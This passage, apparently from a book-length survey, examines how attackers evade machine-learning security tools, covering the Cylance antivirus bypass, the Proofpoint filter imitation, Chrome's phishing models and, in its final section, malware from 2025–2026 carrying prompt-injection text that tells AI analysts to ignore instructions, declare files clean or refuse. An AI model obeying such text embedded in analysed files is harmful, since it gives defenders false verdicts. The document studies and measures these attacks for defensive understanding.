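The weakness was in the network itself. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to classify the listed programs correctly, and that the network had learned to treat text from those programs as strong evidence of a harmless file. Permeh more or less conceded this, telling Vice that in training a model on good files, "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

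Training could easily produce this result. A game that sets off false alarms shares features with malware, so a network can classify it as benign only by giving weight to something that malware lacks. The game's own text works well for this in the training data, because it appears in the game and in almost no malware. The licence text in the invented ransomware example prevented false alarms on backup programs in the same way. Unlike the exception list, the network counted partial resemblance to the game as evidence that a file was benign, so a file that shared only its text with the game could be classified as benign.

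The role of the exception list remains a conjecture, because nobody outside Cylance could retrain the network without the listed games and compare the results. The bias may also have been wider than the first reports suggested, since Skylight Cyber wrote in an update of 7 September 2019 that text from many other games worked just as well. Perhaps the network favoured games in general, or games share text because their makers build them from the same components. In either case, removing one game from the list could not have solved the problem.

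### The repair

Cylance updated its cloud-based scoring within three days and sent a new version to customers' computers soon after. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the company's description of the repair, which had three parts:

1. The parser, the component that extracts features from a file, now checked for signs of manipulation and kept manipulated features from affecting the score.
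2. Cylance changed the model to detect when certain features became "proportionally overweight", meaning that they contributed too much of the result.
3. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The second part comes closest to addressing the underlying fault, that one kind of evidence could outweigh everything else in the file. The third would increase false alarms if those features had been preventing them, as the licence text did. Ashkenazy argued to Vice that Cylance could not easily retrain the model without losing accuracy or flagging games again, while Permeh expected retraining to be quick. Cylance published no detection or false-alarm rates for the repaired model that would show who was right.

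The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because attacks against neural networks had succeeded in other fields, such as face recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. It advised customers to keep other layers of detection.

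Some evidence for CERT's judgement existed by then. Xu and colleagues had defeated PDF classifiers in 2016, and earlier in 2019 Demetrio and colleagues had altered Windows programs to evade MalConv. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) later reported that its altered programs fooled some commercial antivirus products, in certain cases 85% of the time. None of this work involved the repaired Cylance model, so CERT's judgement about that product is a well-founded expectation rather than a finding.

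Cylance told CERT that it had "fully remediated" the flaw. But in September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, which Cylance sold under another name. Cylance had told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight had no way to check.

### Publishing without warning

Skylight Cyber did not tell Cylance about the flaw before publishing. Ashkenazy explained to SearchSecurity that he and Zini saw it as "a passive bypass", not a software vulnerability. The project, including the blog post, took about a week. They chose Cylance because it was respected, easy to obtain, and more reliant on AI than its competitors.

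The sharpest criticism came from the technology writer Larry Loeb (2019), who accepted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that the finding was real but called the way the firm released it "completely irresponsible". Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix before publishing a flaw.

Calling the flaw a mere bypass is a weak excuse. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one. An antivirus program that passes known ransomware because text has been added to it surely qualifies, and Cylance itself called the flaw a vulnerability. Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who co-wrote the paper, had also written CERT's notice on Cylance. The paper notes that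 researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to publish without warning the algorithm's developers or users, and that vendors are hard to notify because no list shows which products use which algorithms. But Skylight Cyber knew which vendor was affected, and as a security firm it would have known the custom of warning a vendor before publishing.

In July the firm withheld the name of the game and the exact text, which limited the harm. It published both in September, in the same update that described the home edition as still exploitable. That decision is harder to defend than the first, since the firm knew home users had no protection from the flaw.

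### Proof Pudding

The second case involved Proofpoint's email filter, which scores incoming messages and passes the acceptable ones to the customer's mail server. It also wrote details of the scoring into the message headers, where customers could use them in other systems. Outsiders could sometimes obtain these headers.

Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected such scores and used them to train their own model to predict the score Proofpoint would give a message. They could then study this imitation to find out what raised or lowered the score. They presented the work at the security conference DerbyCon on 7 September 2019, according to InfoconDB's *42* (2019), and called their published code Proof Pudding. The flaw has an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, which states that the imitation can help an attacker write emails that receive better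 scores. CERT's notice on Cylance lists no CVE number.

It is less clear how well this worked against the real filter. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers bypassed the live system, but neither entry gives a success rate comparable to those for Cylance.

Proofpoint disputed the impact and rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 for severity in its *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title swaps two digits of the CVE number. The researchers had modelled an interim score from a component that detects only spam, not malware, and the product did not use this score directly to block anything. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a newer component that adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient.

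These are serious objections, especially the last, that each recipient's mail is scored separately. Graham made the same argument for personal spam filters, that a spammer cannot use one list of innocent words against everybody. The other objections depend on facts that Proofpoint did not publish. An interim score may reveal a lot if the final verdict depends on it indirectly, and frequent new rules do not help much if the weights that the imitation has captured stay the same.

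Proofpoint advised customers to have the filter reject mail for addresses that do not exist. Otherwise the customer's mail server might return such a message to its sender with the filter's scores attached. Customers could also switch off the score headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

### Inspecting the model and learning from its scores

Spring and colleagues distinguish query access from full access, where an attacker can load a model and examine its parts. Skylight Cyber had full access because Cylance delivered the trained model to every customer's computer. Google's Chrome browser exposed its phishing filter in the same way, and researchers extracted that model too. Pearce and Landers had only query access, like the spammers in the good-word experiments. But they received scores, which are more informative than verdicts because a sender can use them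 to see how close a message came to the threshold.

With full access to Cylance's model, Skylight Cyber could get exact scores for as many files as it liked without Cylance seeing them, and could look up which features depended on text. An imitation of a mail filter gives only approximate scores. Its makers have to obtain scores from the real filter, which may detect unusual mail, and the imitation can go out of date when the vendor changes the filter. Cylance changed its model about twice a year, so a weakness found in one copy could remain useful for months.

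Spring and colleagues cite work showing that in special cases an attacker can reconstruct a model almost exactly from its answers to carefully chosen inputs. In both 2019 cases, the vendor made the attacker's work easier than necessary by exposing the model's scores. Cylance's program wrote them to a log file, and Proofpoint's filter added them to the emails it processed.

### News stories inside TrickBot and Emotet

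CERT warned that even unsophisticated attackers could exploit the Cylance flaw, but none of these accounts identifies a criminal who did so or who used an imitation of Proofpoint's filter. The closest thing to criminal use was reported in January 2020, when BleepingComputer wrote that samples of TrickBot, a family of malware that steals banking and personal data, contained text from news articles about President Trump's impeachment.

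Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) adds that the text was in the program's name and description fields, which do not affect what the program does. The company found similar text in samples of Emotet, which often installed TrickBot on computers it had infected. By March the text came from coronavirus stories. Skylight Cyber's tests had included both families, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*.

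Several researchers and companies saw the text, so there is little doubt that it was there, but its purpose is less certain. Vitali Kremez, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the malware's makers added harmless text to get past machine-learning engines that examine files without running them. He inferred this from the files, and the reports include no messages or tools from the criminals that confirm it.

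BleepingComputer's broader explanation is that the text came from crypters, programs that malware developers commonly use to encrypt or scramble malicious code so that antivirus products will not recognise it. Crypters commonly add harmless text from books or news articles, which developers hope security software has whitelisted. If so, the makers of TrickBot and Emotet may have wanted to evade antivirus products in general, without thinking about learned models. They may not even have chosen the text, if it came with the crypter. The practice was not new in 2020, so there is no reason to assume that they got the idea from Skylight Cyber.

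It is also unclear whether the news text helped. SC Magazine's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* says nobody knew how effective the tactic was, and Paganini, in *Coronavirus news used by Emotet and Trickbot to evade detection*, says only that such samples "could" get past AI systems. Skylight Cyber had chosen its text after studying one product's model. Ordinary news text is more like the passages from novels that spammers pasted into their mail in 2003, which hardly changed the score in Graham's filter. Using half a sentence from CNN as a program's official name may even make the program easier to spot.

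Deep Instinct's *Why Emotet's Latest Wave is Harder to Catch than Ever Before* (2020) analysed 38,000 samples from July and found that Emotet's loader, which unpacks and starts the malware, contained a lot of harmless code that seemed to come from Microsoft software. In one sample, only 16.22% of the code ran. Deep Instinct concluded that Emotet's developers had inserted the rest to mislead AI-based detectors.

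That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Most programs leave much of their code unused in any single run, and the Microsoft code probably came from a standard library that is compiled into many programs. Deep Instinct did not remove the harmless code and test whether detection improved. The company also sells AI-based detectors, so it had a commercial interest in suggesting that leading criminals had to work around them.

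In September 2020, the security company Zix found text from a CNN article about the protests in Kenosha, Wisconsin, inside an email attachment that carried TrickBot. In *Text of Kenosha Protests Article Used for Word Stuffing in TrickBot Attachment*, Zix wrote that the text was meant to mislead mail filters and, more probably, machine-learning classifiers. This too was an inference from the file. Zix's own filter caught the message.

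## Phishing pages and the filter in the Chrome browser

A phishing page imitates a site that people trust, such as a bank's login page, to collect their passwords. Google's Chrome browser checks for such pages with learned models that run on the user's computer. As with Cylance's antivirus program, this gives every attacker a copy of the detector. Researchers used their copies to get every phishing page they tried past Chrome's models, in 2016 and again in 2023. The tricks phishers themselves have used against a commercial detector look much cruder.

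### How a browser scores a page

A browser's first protection against phishing is a blocklist of known phishing addresses. Blocklists seldom flag harmless sites, but they cannot cover a new page until someone has found it. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 75% of victims reached a phishing page before the blocklist included it. Some phishers also use cloaking, in which their server sends a harmless page to security companies' automated visitors and the fake login page to everyone else. A model inside the browser can get around both problems because it examines the page the user sees, as soon as it appears.

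Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), described the model that Chrome then used. It had 1,009 features. Some concerned web addresses, such as whether the page's own URL used an IP address instead of a domain name, or which words it contained. Structural features covered whether the page had a form or a password field, how many scripts it contained, and what share of its links and images came from other sites. The rest were 432 words and phrases, in several languages, that might appear in the page's text.

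Chrome combined these features in 2,130 scoring rules. The first rule was a constant, and each of the others multiplied a weight w by the values v of one to four features:

L = w₁ + Σ wᵢ · vᵢ₁ · vᵢ₂ · …

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Each feature was 1 if present and 0 if absent, or a fraction for quantities such as the share of outside links. A rule with several yes-or-no features therefore counted only if the page had all of them. The model is a logistic regression, which is again a weighted sum, but some terms combine several features. Chrome treated a page as phishing if its score was at least 0.5, which corresponds to L = 0.

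Google trained the parent model on its own servers, using about ten million addresses from the previous three months. It accepted at most 150 addresses a week from any one domain, to limit any single site's influence on the weights. The limit makes poisoning difficult, but it does not stop anyone from reading the finished model.

### A hundred pages past the 2016 filter

Chrome had more than a billion users in 2015, and each had a copy of the model. Google had tried to hide the model's contents by storing its features as hashes, codes that nobody can directly convert back into text. Liang and colleagues still identified 815 of the 1,009 features. They recovered 84.8% of the rules completely and another 9.2% in part.

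They then altered 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection of reported phishing sites. In one test they added features that lowered a page's score, and in the other they removed features that raised it. All 100 pages got past the filter in both tests.

The researchers withheld the names of the features they used, but they did report the kinds. Features of all three kinds could count in a page's favour, and any one kind was enough to get every page through:

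| Kind of feature added | Average number needed | Most needed for any page |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 2.5 | 10 |
| Structure | 2.2 | 6 |
| Words and phrases | 3.7 | 17 |

The features that counted against a page included structural features and particular words. Planning their removal was harder because the same feature could appear both in rules that raised the score and in rules that lowered it. Even so, no page needed more than five removals.

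An imitation of Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986 before the researchers altered it. After they added six phrases that counted in its favour, the score fell to 0.2784 and Chrome displayed the page. Although the original score was close to 1, it corresponded to an L of only about 6.6, and the six phrases lowered L by about 7.5, or 1.25 each on average. When the researchers instead disguised four phrases that counted against the page, the score fell to 0.4591, which was also low enough for Chrome to display it.

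The added phrases are clear examples of shortcut features, since a fake login page collects passwords equally well with or without them. According to Liang and colleagues, Google's developers believed that a phisher could not disguise a page from the filter while keeping it useful and similar to the original. The developers seem to have overlooked that a page can contain text its visitors do not see, although spam had contained such text for more than a decade.

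A hundred pages from one source are a small sample, and the weights come from one version of Chrome. The browser regularly fetched new versions of the model, so Google could have changed those weights quickly. But attackers would have received each new version at the same time as everyone else.

### Classifying a screenshot

Liang and colleagues suggested replacing the logistic regression with a deep neural network. They expected it to be naturally resistant to the kind of attack they had carried out, because people can rarely interpret the features such a network computes. Google later added a neural network to the filter, and three of the 2016 researchers, including Liang, then helped to test it.

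Miao, Feng and colleagues explain in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) that the new network classifies a screenshot of the page, which Chrome first shrinks to 48 by 48 pixels. The network produces one score for harmless pages and 18 for different types of phishing, each with its own threshold. Google has not published the types, but they probably correspond to frequently imitated brands such as Microsoft and Netflix.

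The researchers collected 135 phishing pages that the network had detected and slightly altered their appearance, after which all 135 got past the network. The test used a modified copy of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, because the browser does not normally classify pages from a local test server. The older logistic regression still ran alongside the network, but it had flagged only 20 of the 135 unaltered pages, and adding words to those 20 still got them past it.

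The alterations were hard to spot. When 23 computer science students looked at altered and unaltered phishing pages for five seconds each, they correctly pointed out an alteration on 34% of the altered pages and reported one on 33% of the pages that had none.

This experiment provides weaker evidence of shortcuts than the one in 2016. The words that Liang and colleagues added had weights because they had helped to predict the label in Google's training data. Miao and colleagues designed tiny changes to suit one particular network, so they may have exploited a quirk of its weights, as Demetrio and colleagues may have done with MalConv. But the result does show that a model is not safe just because nobody can interpret its features, since an attacker who has a copy can calculate which changes will lower the score without knowing what any feature means.

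Two simple defences recovered much of the lost detection. After training on 50 of the altered pages, the network caught all of the other 85. Without retraining, it caught 92 of the 135 when the screenshots were filtered to remove fine detail. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers made all the alterations by the same method and did not adapt it to the defences. They also did not report how many harmless pages the network flagged with either defence.

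### How much phishing Chrome catches

Pourmohamad and colleagues tested successive versions of Chrome's filter between 2019 and 2023 and found that it missed most of the phishing pages they gave it. Phishers therefore have little reason to study the filter.

In May 2020 the researchers visited 300 pages from PhishTank. The logistic regression scored only 66% of them and recognised 14% of those, or about 9% of all 300. The date of the 14% is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives a miss rate of 96% for May 2020 and reports 14% as the result for the newest version tested. The detection rate was low in either case.

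The researchers did not measure false alarms. Google may have accepted many missed phishing pages to keep false alarms rare, since the filter checks pages for billions of people. Google did adjust this balance. The threshold stayed at 0.5 until September 2020, and later versions used about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again, each with a new model.

The filter never scored 34% of the pages. Pourmohamad and colleagues cite these pages as evidence that real attackers have avoided classification altogether, but their own breakdown of the failures does not support this well. More than a third of the failures happened because the model did not load, and many others because the browser did not capture the page properly. Only 11% came from the step that extracts the page's features, which has a half-second limit. The researchers showed that an attacker could obstruct this step, but these pages may simply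 have been slow.

The researchers also tested whether the filter helps protect other users. When the model flags a page, Chrome reports it to Google, which can add the address to a blocklist that Firefox and Safari also use. The researchers put up harmless copies of phishing pages and visited them without reporting them. In May 2020, Google blocked one of 175 such sites. It blocked nearly all the sites they did report, so the blocklist worked, but the browser's model contributed almost nothing to it.

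Google acknowledged the problem in February 2021, and by April 2023 the results had improved:

| Sites that nobody reported, April 2023 | Tested | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login form, no cloaking | 105 | 57 |
| Login form, with cloaking | 70 | 4 |
| No login form on the first page, no cloaking | 70 | 0 |

Google blocked none of the sites in the first half hour and only 10% of the uncloaked login sites in the first hour. The median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours, according to one study, so many victims would have visited the sites before Google blocked them.

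The last row of the table suggests another shortcut. Visitors to those sites had to scan a code or take some other step before they reached the login form. Pourmohamad and colleagues suspect that the filter relies too heavily on the presence of a form. That is plausible, but the pages without a form also came from a different phishing kit (a ready-made package for building such sites) and imitated a different site. Nobody tested whether adding a form would make Google block them. The decision to block also involves a check on Google's servers, which outsiders cannot examine.

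A phisher has to collect the password somehow, but the login form does not have to be on the page that the browser examines first, so it is not a conserved feature of that page. Tong and colleagues had the same difficulty with PDF files whose scripts were in places the classifier did not record.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Chrome's filter since April 2023, so it is not publicly known how well the current filter works or how easily it can be evaded. Researchers were still quoting the 14% in 2026, although it describes only the older of the two models and is at least three years old.

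### The cheapest change that works

Pourmohamad and colleagues found that every feature Chrome's phishing filter used was available on the user's own machine, and that the browser had to extract the features quickly. These constraints prevent Chrome's designers from using features that must be looked up elsewhere, such as a domain's age or reputation. The remaining features describe the page and its address, most of which the phisher controls.

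*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) used a public benchmark of 11,055 websites with 30 features each to measure how much this matters. Every feature has the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of legitimate sites). The paper assigned a cost to each change an attacker could make, where one unit stands for something a phisher can do within a day and four units for something that takes several weeks. For surface features, such as where the page's links lead, moving from −1 to 0 costs 1 unit and moving from −1 to +1 costs 2. For features such as the domain's age or the site's traffic, the same changes cost 4 and 8.

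The total cost C of turning a page x into an altered page x′ is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. The minimal evasion cost (MEC) of a page is the lowest total that makes the detector f pass it:

MEC(x) = min { C(x → x′) : f(x′) = legitimate }

Allagan and colleagues computed this for 300 phishing sites that all four of their models had detected:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered sites | Median MEC | Share of changes that fell on three features |
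|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost (another form of boosted trees) | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

By this measure, the most accurate model was no harder to evade than the least accurate one. For the gradient-boosted trees, the three features were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and where its form sends the data. All three are cheap to change. For example, a phisher can get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt.

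The researchers explain the equal medians by a "cost floor". Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest possible change to a single feature, and suppose that a share α of the detected phishing pages would pass after one change at that price. Then

P(MEC ≤ c_min | detected) ≥ α

At least a fraction α of pages have a minimal evasion cost of c_min or less. If α is at least one half, the median cost is also at most c_min.

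The proposition is true almost by definition, as the researchers admit, and it explains less than they suggest. In their data c_min was 1, but only about 31% of the pages could pass at that value, so the proposition does not explain the experimental finding that the median was 2 for every model. It also takes α as given, although α depends on the model as well as on the features. A model that ignored every easily changed feature would have an α of zero, though this amounts to removing those features.

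A better reason why a more sophisticated model often cannot help is that the features may not distinguish phishing pages from legitimate ones. Suppose the only feature that separates a phishing page from many legitimate pages is its certificate. Once the phisher installs a normal certificate, no model using these features can tell the page from those legitimate ones, just as none could tell the invented ransomware from the backup program.

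Choosing features that are harder to manipulate helps only if no easy one remains decisive. Allagan and colleagues retrained the models on eight features, most of them hard to manipulate, but kept the certificate among them. Accuracy fell to between 87% and 90%, and the median evasion cost was still 2, because nearly every lowest-cost evasion began with the certificate. They then assumed that phishers could not make the hard-to-manipulate features look fully legitimate. Under this restriction, 17% to 19% of the pages could not get past the three tree-based models, but every page could still get past the logistic regression.

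The median of 2 is meaningful only under these effort scores. When the researchers doubled the scores for all surface changes, the median doubled to 4, though the same three features remained the most popular. Some of the scores are also debatable. An old domain counts as 8 units in the model, but a phisher who breaks into an established site gets one at once. The benchmark dates from 2015 and lacks newer evidence such as visual similarity to a known brand. The researchers also changed numbers in a table rather than building altered pages, and a real page may not allow every combination.

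### Attackers who have to guess

The attacker in that study always finds the change that uses the least budget, which in practice requires many verdicts from the detector. Limiting the attacker to 50 tries made little difference. At a budget of 2, it raised the share of pages the models still caught by at most 8 percentage points. An attacker who sees no verdicts does much worse.

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested detectors against a phisher who knows some of the features they probably use, alters the page accordingly and never learns whether the changes worked. The researchers built 18 detectors from two data sets, three learning methods and three sets of features, and repeated every experiment 50 times with different samples. They altered real pages and addresses, so a phisher could make the same changes.

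The reported loss from these easy changes was 3% to 10%. For one random forest that used all the features, the loss was so small that it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22). Any effect on that detector must have been small, though the result does not prove that it was immune.

Other detectors did worse than the summary suggests. On the second data set, the share of phishing pages caught fell from 86% to 36% for a logistic regression, and from nearly 95% to about 80% for a random forest and a neural network. The learning methods were the same on both data sets, so the data a detector learns from can matter as much as the method.

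Guessing how to evade a detector can also backfire on the attacker. One random forest that used only the pages' addresses caught 56% of the unaltered phishing pages. It caught about 84% after the simulated phisher changed the addresses, because the changes made them look more suspicious. Spammers had made the same mistake with Hotmail's filters when they padded their mail with random dictionary words.

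The two studies are therefore compatible. There is often an easy change that evades the detector, but the attacker needs information to find it. When Apruzzese and colleagues let their attacker change the features directly inside the detector, most detectors that used all the features failed. Most phishers lack that kind of access, but they can study a model that comes with a browser, as anyone can.

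Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that many phishers would bother to evade the model. Phishing is a cheap crime in which most attempts fail, and a page that evades the model may still be on a blocklist a few hours later. This is a good argument against a phisher spending days on a single page, but it is weaker for a model like Chrome's, because one person can do the work once and sell the result to many others, just as phishing kits already spare buyers the work of building pages.

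### What phishers did

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector. Many research attacks use gradients to calculate which small changes to an input will be most effective. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, report that the company's detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month. They do not say how many it caught, so the miss rate cannot be calculated from this figure.

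The investigators identified 100 pages from July 2022 that seemed to contain evasive changes. The detector compared a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. The pages had blurry logos, background patterns and similar alterations, some of which most people would have noticed. To make such changes, an attacker needs only a rough idea that the detector looks at logos, not a copy of the model or any mathematics.

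Even that idea may give some of the phishers too much credit, because a blurry logo can also result from careless copying, and nothing on the pages shows what their makers intended. The sample contains only pages that passed, so it does not show how often the same tricks failed. None of these studies identifies a phisher who read Chrome's model as Liang and colleagues did.

A logo is hard for a phisher to give up because it helps convince the victim. The phisher can blur it until the detector no longer recognises it, but the blurring may make people suspicious. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 participants. Half judged a mix of legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages and phishing pages that had evaded a detector, some from the July 2022 collection and some made by the researchers.

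Participants recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The evasive pages may also have been worse imitations in other respects, so the evasive changes may not fully explain the difference. All participants knew that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home.

A phishing page can evade a detector without becoming less convincing to people. The researchers altered their own pages in four ways to get past a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages. Participants noticed the pages with added spelling mistakes more often, but pages with the other three kinds of change, including a new background image, deceived them about as well as unaltered phishing pages did.

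## Malware that carries text for AI analysts, 2025–2026

Since January 2025, some malware authors have included plain-English text in their files addressed to the language models that might examine them. They ask for a clean verdict, try to provoke a refusal, or try to convince the model that its tools have failed. In tests, such text sometimes changed the verdict and sometimes helped reveal that the file was malicious.

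### How a file's text reaches the model

A script is already text, so an analysis system can pass it directly to a language model. With a compiled program, the system first extracts readable text, such as error messages and web addresses, or uses a decompiler to turn the machine code into something like source code. It then sends this material to the model and asks, for example, whether the file is malicious or what one of its functions does.

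The model may return a summary or a verdict. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes how its Code Insight feature uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to summarize what an add-on for an AI agent actually does, regardless of what its documentation claims. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) introduces a system from the company Knostic that labels code editor extensions as benign, suspicious or malicious. In other setups, described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), a model works through a program with the analyst and sometimes has permission to run commands, so misleading it could do more harm than a wrong label would.

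The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents as one stream of text. If a sentence in the file looks like an instruction, the model may follow it as though the analyst had written it. This is called prompt injection. The security company ESET notes that current language models have no reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Older file classifiers did not have this problem. MalConv, for example, read any text inside a program only as bytes that raised or lowered a score.

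Adding such text takes the attacker almost no effort, since a computer ignores comments in a script and unused text in a compiled program. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a report from Cisco's security research group Talos, contrasts this text, which must be readable to affect a language model, with packing and similar tricks, which make the program's code harder to analyze.

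### From FRUITSHELL to GuardBreaker

The first malware that Fetterman places in this category is FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 whose variables are named after fruits. It is a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on the victim's computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI systems that they need not analyse the file and describes the script as a harmless calculation, but the code contains no such calculation. The malware's author evidently wanted a benign verdict or no analysis at all. Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers were using FRUITSHELL, but this does not show that the comment ever misled a model.

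In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malware sample named Skynet by its author to VirusTotal. It contained text telling any AI model analyzing it to forget its earlier instructions, take on a different task and reply that it had found no malware. The program also looked for signs of a sandbox and collected information about the computer, but it printed the data it was supposed to steal instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research thought it was probably an experiment or an isolated component.

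Check Point tested the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. According to the news site The Tech Panda, a model also listed the attempted prompt injection among its findings. Because the test used one clumsily written passage and two models, it provides little evidence about better attempts or other models. Check Point expected better attempts to follow. It compared the situation to the arrival of sandboxes, which led malware authors to invent hundreds of ways to detect or escape them.

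By March 2026 the technique had appeared on the network of Cloudflare, a web services company whose customers can run small programs there, called Workers. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that its researchers, investigating a surge of scripts that misused the service to relay internet traffic, found one with thousands of lines of notices to AI systems in several languages. The notices claimed that the code was safe. Cloudflare then measured the effect of such notices.

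In June 2026 attackers used similar text in the Hades campaign, which spread malicious software packages. Developers download packages from public collections to use in their own programs, so one bad package can reach many victims. According to ESET, the security company Socket found such packages with fake system instructions, and content that would violate a model's usage policies, placed ahead of the malicious code. ESET also cites StepSecurity, another security company, which reported on the same broader campaign and found a prompt telling the model to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean. The attackers were thus trying both to make models refuse to analyze the packages and to make them report malicious packages as safe. ESET does not report that either attempt fooled a scanner.

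Gaslight, macOS malware that became public in the same month, was meant to make the model respond as if its analysis tool had failed. If this works, an automated system may stop or return an error. Whether that helps the malware depends on what the system does with files it could not analyse.

The text that ESET named GuardBreaker, which became public in August and September 2026, was meant only to make a language model refuse. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, put it in a comment in a script used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. The comment contained a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon, which language models are trained to decline. The group apparently hoped that the model would refuse before analyzing the malicious code. ESET's report gives no evidence that the tactic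 worked.

These passages have a clearer purpose than the news stories inside TrickBot and Emotet, which may have come from a standard tool for disguising malware. FRUITSHELL's comment is explicitly addressed to AI systems, and Skynet's passage makes sense only if addressed to them. GuardBreaker's comment does not mention a scanner, but it is hard to think of another reason to put a weapons request in an installation script. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099's malware had checked whether well-known analysis tools were running, so the group was already considering how defenders would examine its files.

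### How often the text works

Fetterman's study covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four malware families, FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, its comment turned up word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four different actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, and at least one was part of a much more advanced collection. The attackers seem to have copied the comment because doing so took no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it worked.

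In Fetterman's tests of language models, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. A typical passage presumably did worse, and a complete security product may have other ways to catch the file.

Thirty-five per cent is well below Skylight Cyber's success rate against Cylance. Attackers also cannot be sure that text that worked in private testing will work against the defender, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, whereas Cylance's network always gave the same file the same score.

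Asking the model several times might therefore help, depending on what causes the 35% rate. If each run had an independent 35% chance of going wrong, three runs would all go wrong only about 4% of the time (0.35³ ≈ 0.043). But if a passage always worked on about one model in three and never on the others, asking a vulnerable model again would not help, and the defender would need to ask a different model.

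Cloudflare tested how much the notices matter. Its researchers took 100 Workers scripts that they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive and inserted varying numbers of comments claiming that the code was safe. They then asked seven models for verdicts, making 18,400 calls in total, or about 26 for each combination of script and model. They did not name the models, but described some as "frontier" and the others as faster and cheaper.

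In an earlier round of 2,700 calls, the researchers had put the notices at the top of short code snippets. This backfired with most of the less expensive models, because they treated so many assurances of safety as suspicious. In the larger experiment, the researchers scattered the comments through whole scripts, and the results varied more. One of the less expensive models detected 90% of the unaltered scripts but only 67% of scripts with as few as 20 added comments. Another flagged 91% of scripts as malicious when they contained 1,000 comments. One frontier model's detection rate hardly changed with small numbers of comments but rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000.

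Cloudflare concludes that the notices work best when they make up less than 1% of the file. At that proportion, the models detected 53.3% of the scripts on average, compared with 67.3% without notices. When notices made up more than a quarter of the file, detection reached 99%.

File size could explain much of this pattern. The same number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file, so the group with few notices would contain many large files, which the models tended to miss anyway. They detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without notices. When Cloudflare compared files of similar size, a moderate number of notices raised detection by 4.9 percentage points in one size group. The fall from 90% to 67% is better evidence that notices can help an attacker, because it comes from comparing the same scripts with and without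 them.

Cloudflare considers file size more important than the notices, and argues that a large amount of harmless code dilutes the model's attention. This is plausible, but Cloudflare's figures for the largest files do not establish it. The models could take in between 376 kilobytes and 2.8 megabytes at once, so none could read a whole file of more than 3 megabytes. The researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts, and in some cases a model may never have received the malicious lines. The result is equally bad for the defender, but the remedy in those cases would be to divide the file or choose the right parts of it, whereas a model that overlooks code it has read needs a different remedy.

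ESET describes a cruder attempt to exploit the same limit, in which the main file of a JavaScript package repeated one flattering phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. The phrase contained no instruction and was meant to use up the space an AI analyst had for reading. Spammers similarly padded their mail with passages from novels, but to make it look innocent.

All 100 of Cloudflare's scripts were malicious, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A model that called every script malicious would have scored 100%. The rise in detection with many notices is an improvement only if the same models do not become just as likely to flag harmless programs that contain text for AI systems.

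### Obeying a file and believing it

Removing the text for AI analysts doesn't change what the malware does, so whether that text counts as a shortcut feature depends on why the model changes its verdict.

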